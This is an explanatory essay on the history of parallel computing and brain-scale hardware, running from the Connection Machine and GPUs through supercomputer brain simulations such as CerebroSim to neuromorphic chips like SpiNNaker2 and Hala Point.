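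Hillis used route-finding to work out what such a machine would need. To find the shortest path between two points in a network, the algorithm labels the starting point 0, its neighbours 1, their neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the destination. All the processors work at once, so a path of three links takes three rounds, however many points the network has. The Graph 500 benchmark now uses essentially the same task to measure TEPS.

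The first model, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time. An ordinary computer sent them all the same instruction, and each processor either carried it out on its own data or ignored it. Engineers call this scheme SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data".

Any processor in the CM-1 could send a message to any other. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*, the wiring formed a 12-dimensional hypercube. The eight corners of an ordinary cube can be labelled with three binary digits so that neighbouring corners differ in one digit. A 12-dimensional hypercube has 4,096 corners with 12-digit labels, and 16 of the CM-1's processors shared each corner. Each step took a message to a neighbouring corner whose label matched the destination's in one more digit, so no message needed more than 12 steps.

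*Final Report*, a student history of the company that built the machine, puts its speed at 1,000 MIPS, the speed Moravec later thought was needed to match one retina. Each processor had only 4,096 bits of memory, so the whole machine had about 34 megabytes, three million times less than the brain's 100 terabytes.

At its launch in 1985, the CM-1 computed depth from pairs of pictures and searched documents. Researchers also used it to recognise objects, plan circuits and visualise flowing liquids. But a concept that needed more than 4,096 bits would not fit in one processor's memory, and data could enter only through the slow front-end computer. Gerard Salton of Cornell University reported "horrible" results when he tried to search text with the CM-1.

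### Why Thinking Machines failed

Hillis had founded the company, Thinking Machines, in 1983 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the businesswoman Sheryl Handler. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) gives the price of a CM-1 as $5 million, while the Computer History Museum's *CM-1* lists a full-size machine at $2.5 million. Few AI laboratories could afford either price. The company sold seven CM-1s, mostly with subsidies from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

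Other scientists had little use for a computer that could not do floating-point arithmetic or run FORTRAN, their usual programming language. The next model, the CM-2, could do both. Many of its first customers ran most of their work on the added floating-point processors and ignored the one-bit processors that the design was based on.

Meanwhile, competitors were building supercomputers from smaller numbers of the microprocessors found in personal computers and workstations. Those chips were cheap and ran existing software. Thinking Machines argued internally for 18 months before adopting the same approach for its CM-5. When the company announced the CM-5 in October 1991, it was slower than the CM-2.

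That August the Wall Street Journal had revealed that DARPA had subsidised about 24 of Thinking Machines' sales. The subsidies came to $55 million, a fifth of the company's revenue until then, and the government ended them. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Taubes blames poor management rather than the usual explanation, the fall in science funding after the Cold War. The company was slow to pursue business customers, and it signed a ten-year lease at about $37 a square foot when a neighbour was paying $8.

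Better management might have saved the company, but a custom processor would still have been expensive. A firm that sells a few dozen machines has to recover its design costs from a few dozen buyers, while a maker of personal computer chips can spread those costs over millions. Parallel hardware became cheap once it also had a mass market, in computer games.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, programs ran faster on each new processor without anyone rewriting them. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the speed of programs that follow a single sequence of instructions grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and more slowly after that. Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, noted that if the earlier trend had continued, Intel would have had a 10-gigahertz chip (10 billion cycles per second) by early 2005. Intel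 had reached 3.4 gigahertz and had just abandoned its plans for a 4-gigahertz chip.

The main obstacle was heat. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard had shown how chips could gain more and faster transistors without using more power. Suppose a new generation of transistors has 0.7 times the dimensions of the last and runs at 0.7 times the voltage. Twice as many fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often. The energy for one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), which falls to 0.7, multiplied by the square of the voltage, which falls to about 0.5. The change in power for the same area of chip is therefore

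2 × 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 1

If the voltage stays the same, the 0.5 becomes 1, and the power doubles with each generation.

In 2005 Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* why voltages had almost stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers must also lower the threshold, but this exponentially increases the current that leaks through the transistor when it is off. By the early 2000s this leakage accounted for a significant part of a chip's power use. Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than transistors improved, which made the heat problem worse.

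Parallelism offered a way round the problem. A circuit that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, so each operation takes less energy. If halving the speed allows a 30% cut in voltage, the energy per operation falls by about half. Two such circuits then do as much work as one at full speed, for about half the power. From 2005 manufacturers put a growing number of complete processors, or cores, on each chip. *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) describes this as partly a response to the failure of Dennard's scaling, and warns that the same failure might soon limit the number of cores.

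Sutter cautioned that two 3-gigahertz cores are not the same as one 6-gigahertz processor, because the cores spend time coordinating and a program written as a single sequence can use only one of them. The total number of operations that $1,000 could buy, the measure used in forecasts like Kurzweil's, kept rising, but only programs that could divide their work got most of the benefit.

### How a graphics processor works

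Chipmakers had always designed graphics processors to do many calculations at once. In 2007 Nvidia, a leading manufacturer, released CUDA, a programming system that made its chips much easier to use for work other than graphics.

A CUDA programmer writes the instructions for one item of data, and the chip runs many copies of them, called threads, on different items. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* explains that the threads run in groups of 32, known as warps. At each clock cycle a scheduler chooses a warp that is ready and issues one instruction to all 32 threads, each of which applies it to its own data. A large chip has a hundred or more sections, each running its own warps, so thousands of threads can be in progress at once.

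This saves circuitry and energy, because the chip fetches and interprets one instruction for 32 calculations. The saving shrinks when threads need to do different things. If half the threads in a warp must add and the other half multiply, one half waits while the other works.

Threads in a warp also use memory efficiently only when they read from neighbouring places. NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* gives an example in which 32 threads each read a 4-byte number. The chip fetches memory in blocks of 32 bytes, so if the numbers are next to one another, four blocks supply all 128 bytes. If they are far apart, the chip fetches 32 blocks, or 1,024 bytes, and uses only 12.5% of them. For scattered synapses stored at one byte each, it would use about 3% of the bytes it fetched.

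Dense matrix multiplication suits these chips almost perfectly. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers. Each input is used 1,000 times, so the chip can fetch it into fast local memory and reuse it. Every thread does the same arithmetic, and the data lie in regular rows. Most of the work in an artificial neural network is matrix multiplication of this kind. One matrix holds the connection strengths between two layers, and the other holds the signals from many images or pieces of text.

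The brain's connections are much less suitable. Each neuron reaches only a few thousand of the others, so a program that simulates them must look up scattered memory addresses. Storing the network as a full matrix would make memory access regular, but nearly every entry would be zero.

A graphics processor issues instructions much as the CM-1 did, and GPU Teaching Kit's *Warps and SIMD Hardware* also calls this scheme SIMD. But a graphics processor's main memory sits outside the processor, the separation Hillis had tried to remove. It also has no equivalent of the CM-1's network for sending messages between any two processors, so programs with irregular connections have to communicate largely through memory.

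### The 2012 image-recognition result

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Their entry missed the right category in all of its five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. The entry averaged the predictions of seven neural networks, but a single network had an error rate of about 18%.

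They trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost roughly $500 each and had 3 gigabytes of memory apiece. The network had 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million adjustable weights. Training took five to six days and went through 1.2 million labelled photographs about 90 times. The network was too big for one card, so the researchers put half the neurons on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. They reported that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train it.

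The network was convolutional, so it applied the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. The card therefore used each weight in many calculations every time it read it from memory, which a graphics processor needs to run efficiently. The basic design dated from the 1980s, so the result supports Hillis's belief that neural networks had been held back by their scale. But the researchers also needed more than a million labelled photographs and better training methods, as well as new hardware.

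Both the hardware and the network were still far from brain-scale. Together, the two cards could perform at most about 3 trillion floating-point operations per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. The brain has over a million times as many synapses as the network had weights. Other researchers had already trained neural networks on graphics cards, but the margin of victory persuaded many in the field to do the same, using hardware whose development gamers had largely paid for.

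### Is intelligence serial or parallel?

Hillis (1992) argued that parallel computers have no obvious upper limit, because one can always add processors. By Amdahl's law, however, extra processors help only if the work can be divided among them. J. Storrs Hall applied this condition to AI in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (human-equivalent processing power). Hall wrote that large numbers of processors will not help much if intelligence is a strongly serial task, but that if it is parallel, "the hardware for AI is basically here".

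Hall thought AI was well suited to parallel computing, mainly because the brain works in parallel. He described the brain's work as vast parallel pattern-matching, and noted that vision, a large part of that work, is close to what graphics processors were designed for. He argued that more conventional AI can also be split into parallel tasks. A chess program can search many lines of play at once, and a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by imitating evolution, can test a whole population of them together. Hall therefore agreed with Minsky that the necessary hardware already existed and that the remaining work was in software.

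The brain's design is good evidence that a parallel method exists, at least for fast tasks such as recognising a face, where the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. But it doesn't show what the method is. Hillis had also called the brain an "existence proof" for parallel computing, and one of his main reasons for building the Connection Machine was to retrieve common-sense knowledge. Years later, according to *Final Report*, he admitted that he had been "personally naive" about how hard common-sense reasoning was. The company had found that the problem needed new algorithms as well as new hardware.

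The brain is also weaker evidence about slow thought, which can involve many more sequential steps. Extra processors cannot start a step that depends on the result of an unfinished one, but they can explore alternatives, or speed up a step whose work can be split among them.

The 2012 network's work was partly parallel and partly serial. To label a photograph, it passed signals through eight layers of adjustable weights in order, with many calculations running in parallel within each layer. Training was much more serial. The network adjusted its weights after every 128 photographs, so 90 passes through the collection required about 840,000 adjustments, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. Training took five to six days, or a little over half a second per adjustment. More processors could have shortened each adjustment, but the adjustments would still have had to happen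 one after another.

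## 2009 to 2026: brain-sized networks simulated on supercomputers

While graphics cards were changing how researchers trained artificial neural networks, other teams used supercomputers to simulate spiking neural networks, in which neurons signal by brief pulses. Their programs advance simulated time in steps, typically of 0.1 or 1 millisecond. In each step, the computer updates every neuron's voltage, finds the neurons that have reached the firing threshold, sends their spikes to the processors that hold the receiving neurons, and adds each spike's effect there. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity.

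The table lists the main runs. A node is one of the separate computers that a fast network joins into a supercomputer.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | Dawn, 147,456 processors | 83 to 1,000 |
| IBM, smaller 2012 run | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| IBM, larger 2012 run | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Sequoia, 1.57 million cores | 1,542 |
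| Random network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68.6 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | – |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

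*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2024 and 2025 runs by size but not by speed, and gives no slowdown factor for its own. By 2012 a supercomputer could already hold as many synapses as a human brain, but running them at the brain's speed has proved much harder.

### IBM's cat-scale cortex and its successors

IBM's project grew quickly at first. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, describes a network 40% the size of a mouse's cortex in December 2006, one the size of a rat's cortex four months later, and one larger than a cat's cortex in November 2009. The mouse and rat networks ran about 10 times slower than real time. The cat-scale network used steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1, so it needed ten times as many steps per simulated second. In one passage Modha says it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and in another he says 83 times.

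The team used this run to forecast when a human-sized cortex could run in real time. The network was about 4.5% of the size of the human cortex, and the machine had a speed of 0.5 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second). Scaling up by size and then by the slowdown gives

0.5 × (1 / 0.045) × 83 ≈ 920 petaflop/s

or roughly 1 exaflop/s (10^18 operations per second). The same scaling turns the machine's 144 terabytes of memory into 3.2 petabytes, and Modha allowed 4. By extending the trend in supercomputer speeds, Modha expected near real-time simulation to become possible in 2019. Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, an announcement from IBM's partner laboratory, also put the requirement at more than an exaflop.

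The cat-scale network had synapses that changed with activity, and its wiring followed statistics from studies of cat cortex. A stimulus spread through it much as experimenters had observed in real brains. But Modha warned that the simulation did not behave like a cat, and that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire a cognitive system.

In 2012, IBM simulated a design for brain-inspired chips. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with six times as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 1,000 in a brain. Simulating half a second of activity took about 13 minutes, which is 1,542 times slower than real time. The team stressed that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. They aimed to reach 10^14 synapses, a target that DARPA had set for its brain-inspired computing programme.

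The smaller run of that year gives a better measure of the distance from a brain, because Modha (2012) reports how often its neurons fired:

16 trillion synapses × 8.1 spikes per second ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 synaptic events

The computer took 388 seconds to process slightly more synaptic events than the roughly 10^14 that a brain handles each second, so it processed them at about one three-hundredth of the brain's rate.

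### The K computer and the human-scale cerebellum

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the whole of Japan's K computer to simulate a network of randomly connected neurons. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, and the team wanted to test the machine and the simulation software, NEST, rather than learn about the brain. The simulation needed about 1 petabyte of memory for 10.4 trillion synapses, or nearly 100 bytes per synapse, compared with the minimum of one byte used in simple comparisons with the brain.

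RIKEN described the network as 1% of the brain's. It had 2% of the brain's neurons and, if a brain has 10^14 synapses, about 10% of its synapses. The 1% figure fits only the synapse count, and only under the high estimate of 10^15. Markus Diesmann, who led the work, expected exascale computers to simulate the whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses, and hoped that such machines would be available within a decade.

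Better software considerably improved performance on the same machine. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, cite another NEST run on the K computer that simulated 16.8 trillion synapses about 800 times slower than real time. A different program, MONET, simulated a cortex model with 24.5 trillion synapses 322 times slower than real time, using only three-quarters of the nodes. Measured by network size multiplied by speed, MONET's performance was nearly 18 times that of the 2013 run. However, MONET is efficient only for networks with mostly short connections, whereas the 2013 network had random ones.

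Yamaura and colleagues used MONET to simulate the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. It holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in 10% of its mass. Almost all of them are tiny granule cells with few connections, and the model averages only 79 synapses per neuron. The wiring is also very regular, so the team could cut the cerebellum into small square tiles, give each tile to a node, and have each node exchange spikes only with its neighbours.

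This worked almost perfectly up to 40,000 nodes. As the researchers enlarged the network and the machine together, the computing time for one second of activity stayed between 425 and 459 seconds. On all 82,944 nodes it rose to 578 seconds. Neurons still took about 150 seconds and synapses about 225, but communication rose from 48 seconds to 202. Yamaura and colleagues suspected that some neighbouring tiles had ended up on distant nodes, and that more nodes meant more waiting for the slowest.

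The simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one simulated second took 10,000 steps. Each step took the full machine about 58 milliseconds, including 20 milliseconds for communication. To run in real time, the computer would have had to finish each step within 0.1 milliseconds. Communication alone would have made the simulation about 200 times too slow.

As a test, the team simulated a reflex that turns the eyes to follow a moving scene. Neurons in the model changed their firing rates within the ranges other researchers had recorded in rabbits, cats, monkeys and mice. The model could not improve the reflex with practice, because its synapses never changed. The machine was also too slow for studying such learning, which takes hours or days in a real cerebellum. Simulating one minute took almost ten hours.

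Yamaura and colleagues expected K's successor, Fugaku, to be 100 times more capable and to run the model in real time. Even with a hundredfold gain in speed, the model would take nearly six seconds to simulate one second of activity, so running it in real time would also require better software. A Japanese supercomputer with 1,024 specialised processors had already simulated a cerebellum the size of a cat's, with 1 billion neurons, in real time.

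### Bigger networks or more detailed neurons

The Digital Brain used graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons in 2024. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that it did so without storing information about individual synapses. Their own software stores this information. On 32 graphics processors, it simulated parts of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, about 15 times slower than real time. Each area needed its own processor because memory was limited.

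Golosio and colleagues estimate that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer. They have tested it on up to 1,024 graphics processors. For larger machines, they had four processes each build its share of a hypothetical larger network. This shows how much memory and set-up time the network would need, but not how fast it would run. They identify the exchange of spikes between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons, on both graphics and ordinary processors.

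In November 2025 a team led from Tokyo simulated a far smaller network in more detail. It modelled a mouse's whole cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Feng and colleagues report that the simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s. That is about 800 million operations per neuron for each second of computing, roughly 3,000 times as many as in CerebroSim. Some of this difference may arise because the two simulations ran at different speeds relative to real time, but a more realistic neuron can clearly take far more arithmetic.

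Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a member of the mouse team, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain now appeared technically feasible, but that making them biologically realistic would require much more experimental data and model building.

### CerebroSim

In September 2026 Feng and colleagues described a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain and the usual round number of synapses. They ran it on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that has led the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines since June, and still did when TOP500 (2026) published its November list. CerebroSim used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. Each node has 608 processor cores and can perform up to 120.6 trillion floating-point operations per second, so their combined peak was

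18,432 × 120.6 trillion ≈ 2,220 petaflop/s

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1% of that peak. Such a low figure is normal for this kind of work. The Fugaku mouse simulation also used only about 1.5% of its nodes' peak. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that LineShine achieves 80% of its peak on a benchmark that solves dense equations, where the data lie in regular blocks, but only 0.8% on one whose sparse data force the processors to make scattered memory reads.

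CerebroSim divides its work among about 295,000 processes, 16 on each node. Each process sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and the average message is only 357 bytes. LineShine's network links need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Measured against the upper figure, an average message uses about 4.4% of a link's capacity.

CerebroSim forwards messages through intermediate processes and bundles those that share the next stop. Standard communication software would send every spike to every process, and each process would have to discard the many it did not need. The best arrangement of CerebroSim's processes is usually a three-dimensional grid that exists only in software. Hillis's Connection Machine had also passed messages from point to point, through a network with many dimensions.

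The program also makes use of the time that signals take to travel along nerve fibres, which averages 76 time steps in the model. CerebroSim first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses spare network capacity to send later ones early. The receiving neurons still respond at the correct simulated time. These changes made the whole application 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication.

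Each node stores each sending neuron's synapses together, but the receiving neurons are scattered through memory, so most of the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data.

Several threads may also update the same neuron at once. Suppose its running total is 10, and two threads are adding 1 and 2. If both read the 10 before either writes a result, the total becomes 11 or 12 instead of 13. Programmers usually prevent this by making one thread wait, but that slows the program. CerebroSim instead gives each thread its own set of receiving neurons. Every thread reads all the incoming spikes but processes only the synapses that lead to its own neurons, so no two threads write to the same place.

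To speed up the reads, the program keeps its most frequently used data in a small, fast part of each node's memory and requests the next synapse while it works on the current one. Requesting data further ahead slowed the program down, because so few synapses are active at any moment that much of the data fetched early was useless.

**Reducing memory use.** CerebroSim saves memory in two ways. First, each process indexes only the sending neurons that have a target among its own neurons. In a test on 144 nodes, this cut memory use to 65% of the original amount. Second, the program can regenerate synapses instead of storing them, as Izhikevich did. When a neuron fires, the program combines the neuron's identity with a few other values to make a seed for a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The sequence determines which neurons receive the spike,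 how strongly and after what delay. Using both methods cut memory use to 21.8% of the original amount.

Feng and colleagues report that regenerating synapses takes negligible extra time. But this works only if a rule created the synapses and nothing has changed them since. Once learning changes a synapse, its strength depends on its history, so the program has to store that strength. A simulation with learning throughout the brain would therefore lose most of the memory saving.

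### Speed and power

Feng and colleagues report that computation took each node between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds as they increased the number of nodes and the size of the network in proportion. They do not state how much brain activity this covered. The simulation ran about 2,900 times slower than real time if it covered one second of activity, or about 290 times slower if it covered ten.

The results do show how far extra nodes can speed up a network of fixed size, which is what real-time simulation requires. The whole-brain network ran almost four times as fast on 18,432 nodes as on 4,608, an efficiency of 94%. A network half that size kept 93% efficiency up to 9,216 nodes but fell to 71% at 18,432, because each node had too little arithmetic to keep it busy while it waited for spikes. The whole-brain network would probably reach the same limit on a larger machine, where each node would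 have less arithmetic to do.

LineShine has a peak of 2.7 exaflop/s and about 13 petabytes of memory, which comfortably exceeds the requirements in IBM's 2009 forecast. The forecast assumed that a larger machine would use its arithmetic capacity as efficiently as the 2009 machine had, but efficiency depends on how well the interconnect and the software carry spikes between nodes. CerebroSim is strong evidence that a computer can hold a network the size of a human brain, but it does not show that a computer can run one in real time.

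LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts in the TOP500 figures, as much as 2.1 million brains at 20 watts each. CerebroSim used 81% of the machine's nodes, which would proportionally draw about 34 megawatts, as much as 1.7 million brains. It may have drawn less, because many of the arithmetic units were idle. But a simulation that runs slower than real time uses more energy for each second of brain activity. If one second of brain activity took 100 seconds to simulate at 34 megawatts, the simulation would use 170 million times as much energy as a brain.

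### The missing wiring diagram

CerebroSim has realistic numbers of neurons and synapses, but its wiring is mostly statistical. Feng and colleagues started with brain scans that divide the cortex into 18,432 small blocks and the rest of the brain into 1,536. A cortical block holds about 870,000 neurons on average. The scans indicate how strongly one block connects with another, and the program uses these strengths as probabilities when choosing individual connections. It also draws the strength and delay of each synapse at random from a bell curve.

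The neurons are also simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, which add up incoming signals, gradually lose the accumulated charge, and fire when the total reaches a threshold. Random background input replaces signals that the model omits. The synapses do not learn, because Feng and colleagues found too little biological evidence to set learning rules for the whole brain.

The team simulated the resting brain both in a normal state and with epilepsy. To compare the two, they plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four blocks in the part of the cortex that handles touch. Firing was steady in the normal version and more irregular in the epileptic one. The plots cover less than a ten-millionth of the model's neurons, and the team acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans of real activity.

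*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that memory capacity and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing power does. It considers the lack of data a more fundamental problem. More computing power would not supply that data. No technique has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have traced complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but these diagrams seldom come with recordings of activity from the same animal, and they usually lack the molecular details that determine how a synapse behaves.

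The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, tracing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. With current methods it would cost more, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, so people have to spend longer correcting the computer's tracings.

Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, CerebroSim does not emulate anyone's brain, because its synapse strengths are random rather than shaped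 by a person's experience.

A model that follows a real brain's wiring can be informative at a much smaller scale. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) describes a fruit fly model that uses the same simple type of neuron as CerebroSim. Its roughly 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses follow the wiring diagram of a real fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain fly models reproduce the known behaviour of some circuits.

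A larger simulation is not always better for answering a question. Bossard and colleagues argue that researchers will still need simpler models, which track the average activity of groups of neurons, however powerful computers become. They cite a spiking model of one human hemisphere that takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate 10 seconds of activity, roughly 94 times slower than real time. At that speed, it is hard to try thousands of settings or fit the model to a particular patient.

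These simulations cannot show whether hardware is what holds back artificial intelligence. Moravec argued that researchers with enough computing power would find programs that do the brain's work, but the supercomputer teams were not looking for such programs. A network with mostly random connections and no learning would probably not think at any speed, so its failure to think is not evidence against him. IBM's largest network in 2012 had about two million times as many synapses as the winner of that year's ImageNet contest had adjustable weights. The ImageNet winner could recognise photographs because its designers had trained it to do so.

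## 2014 to 2026: neuromorphic chips and the distance to a human brain

Supercomputer simulations of the brain spend much of their time fetching synapse data scattered across memory and passing spikes between processors. Engineers design neuromorphic chips to do both more efficiently by keeping memory next to processing and communicating through brief events, as neurons do.

*Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in Nature by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, traces the field to a 1990 article by Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology. Mead wanted to use the physics of transistors directly, so that currents in a circuit would behave like currents in a nerve cell. One early result was a silicon retina with about 2,500 artificial neurons. The largest machines today are digital. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and drew about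 0.07 watts. It followed the design that IBM had simulated on Sequoia two years earlier.

### How a neuromorphic chip works

SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden University of Technology (TU Dresden) and the University of Manchester, shows the main ideas. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe 152 small processor cores, each with 128 kilobytes of its own memory. A core simulates up to about 1,000 neurons by attending to them in turn, usually in steps of one millisecond. When one of its neurons fires:

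1. The core sends out a 40-bit packet. The packet contains the sending neuron's 32-bit identity but no list of destinations.
2. A router at the centre of the chip compares the identity with a table of about 16,000 entries. An entry can leave some bits open, so one entry can cover a whole group of neurons. It lists the cores and neighbouring chips that need the packet.
3. The router copies the packet only where the routes divide. A spike on its way to many distant neurons therefore crosses the shared part of the route once.
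4. Each receiving core looks up the sender's synapses in memory and adds their strengths to the totals of the neurons they lead to.

CerebroSim's messages averaged 357 bytes, which was too short to use LineShine's network efficiently. SpiNNaker2's packets are only 5 bytes long, but its designers built the router for packets of that size.

Mayr, Höppner and Furber (2019) explain in *SpiNNaker 2* that the machine runs in real time, so one millisecond of computing stands for one millisecond in the brain. Packets therefore do not need to carry the time of the spike, but they must arrive within the millisecond, even in a machine that fills several racks.

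A core with no incoming spikes has almost nothing to do. The Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes says in Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that his group's systems put such cores to sleep. SpiNNaker2 can also lower a core's voltage and clock speed when few spikes arrive. An idle chip draws less than a quarter of a watt.

Designers have disagreed about where to keep the synapses. Intel's Loihi 2 keeps them all on the processor chip. SpiNNaker2 has only 19 megabytes on the chip, but according to *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) it also has a separate 2-gigabyte memory chip. The memory chip holds a hundred times as much, but reading from it uses much of the energy that neuromorphic designs are supposed to save.

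### The largest machines

| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, 2014 | 1 | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | 0.07 watts |
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 57,600 | About 1 billion | – | – | About 100 kilowatts |
| Hala Point (Loihi 2), 2024 | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | Up to 2.6 kilowatts |
| SpiNNcloud (SpiNNaker2), 2025 | About 35,000 | 5 billion | About 5 trillion | About 1,000 | 70 to 175 kilowatts |
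| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | 960 | Over 2 billion | About 100 billion | About 45 | About 2 kilowatts |
| Human brain | – | 86 billion | 100 trillion | About 1,200 | 20 watts |

These figures are capacities, and researchers have not necessarily run networks that large. Kudithipudi and colleagues put the largest number of neurons implemented on the first SpiNNaker at 235 million, about a quarter of its nominal capacity.

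TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) announced the start of SpiNNcloud, with 35,000 chips and over five million cores. *SpiNNaker 2*, a community-written hardware page, lists 152 million synapses and 2 to 5 watts per chip. The table multiplies these figures by the number of chips, so its power estimate leaves out cooling and other equipment. An earlier TU Dresden announcement (2024) gave the machine 10 billion neurons and "10 bill. synapses". The university probably meant 10 trillion synapses, since the German word *Billion* means a trillion and 10 billion would be only one synapse per neuron.

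DeepSouth, which Western Sydney University announced in 2023, does not fit the table well. Its builders used field-programmable gate arrays, mass-produced chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange, and advertised a speed of 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. That is about twice the brain's 10^14 synaptic events per second, but it does not show how large a network the machine can hold.

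Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026. According to eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*, SpiNNcloud sells machines of up to 10 million cores with 1,000 neurons each, or 10 billion neurons in total. Above that size, the network cannot deliver every packet within a millisecond. But in June 2026, TU Dresden's *Dresden Science Night 2026* still described the university's own machine, half that size, as the world's largest.

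### Scaling Hala Point to a human brain

Intel (2024) built Hala Point for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in a case the size of a microwave oven. The number of these machines that would match a human brain depends on what one counts:

By neurons: 86 billion / 1.15 billion ≈ 75 machines

By synapses: 100 trillion / 128 billion ≈ 780 machines

A machine has to hold the synapses as well as the neurons, so the larger number applies:

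780 × 1,152 ≈ 900,000 chips

780 × 2,600 watts ≈ 2 megawatts

That is as much power as 100,000 brains use. If a brain has 3 × 10^14 synapses, all these figures triple.

The estimate leaves out the equipment for connecting 780 machines. Hala Point's cores can exchange 3.5 petabytes per second with one another, but its chips can exchange only 5 terabytes per second. A network with many long-distance connections would overload the links between chips long before it used the full capacity of the cores.

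However, 2,600 watts is Hala Point's maximum power draw. One machine can process 380 trillion synapses per second, which exceeds the brain's event rate, and 780 machines could handle about 3,000 times the brain's rate. They would be almost idle while simulating a brain in real time, so they would draw less than 2 megawatts.

Time-multiplexing cannot turn this spare speed into room for more synapses. Hala Point already uses the technique, with each of its 140,544 cores serving about 8,200 neurons in turn. But each synapse's strength has to stay in memory while the circuit works on other synapses, so making the circuit faster reduces how many circuits are needed but not how much memory. A neuron needs only a few stored numbers of its own, while its thousand or more synapses each need at least one. The fast memory on a processor chip normally takes six transistors per bit, compared with one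 transistor and a capacitor in ordinary main memory.

Designers can therefore add neurons much more easily than synapses, and Intel did so. Its 2020 machine, Pohoiki Springs, had 100 million neurons on more than 750 chips, and Hala Point has 11 times as many neurons. But the total number of synapses rose by only about 30%, entirely because Hala Point uses more chips. Each of the older Loihi chips in Pohoiki Springs held about 128 million synapses, slightly more than each chip in Hala Point.

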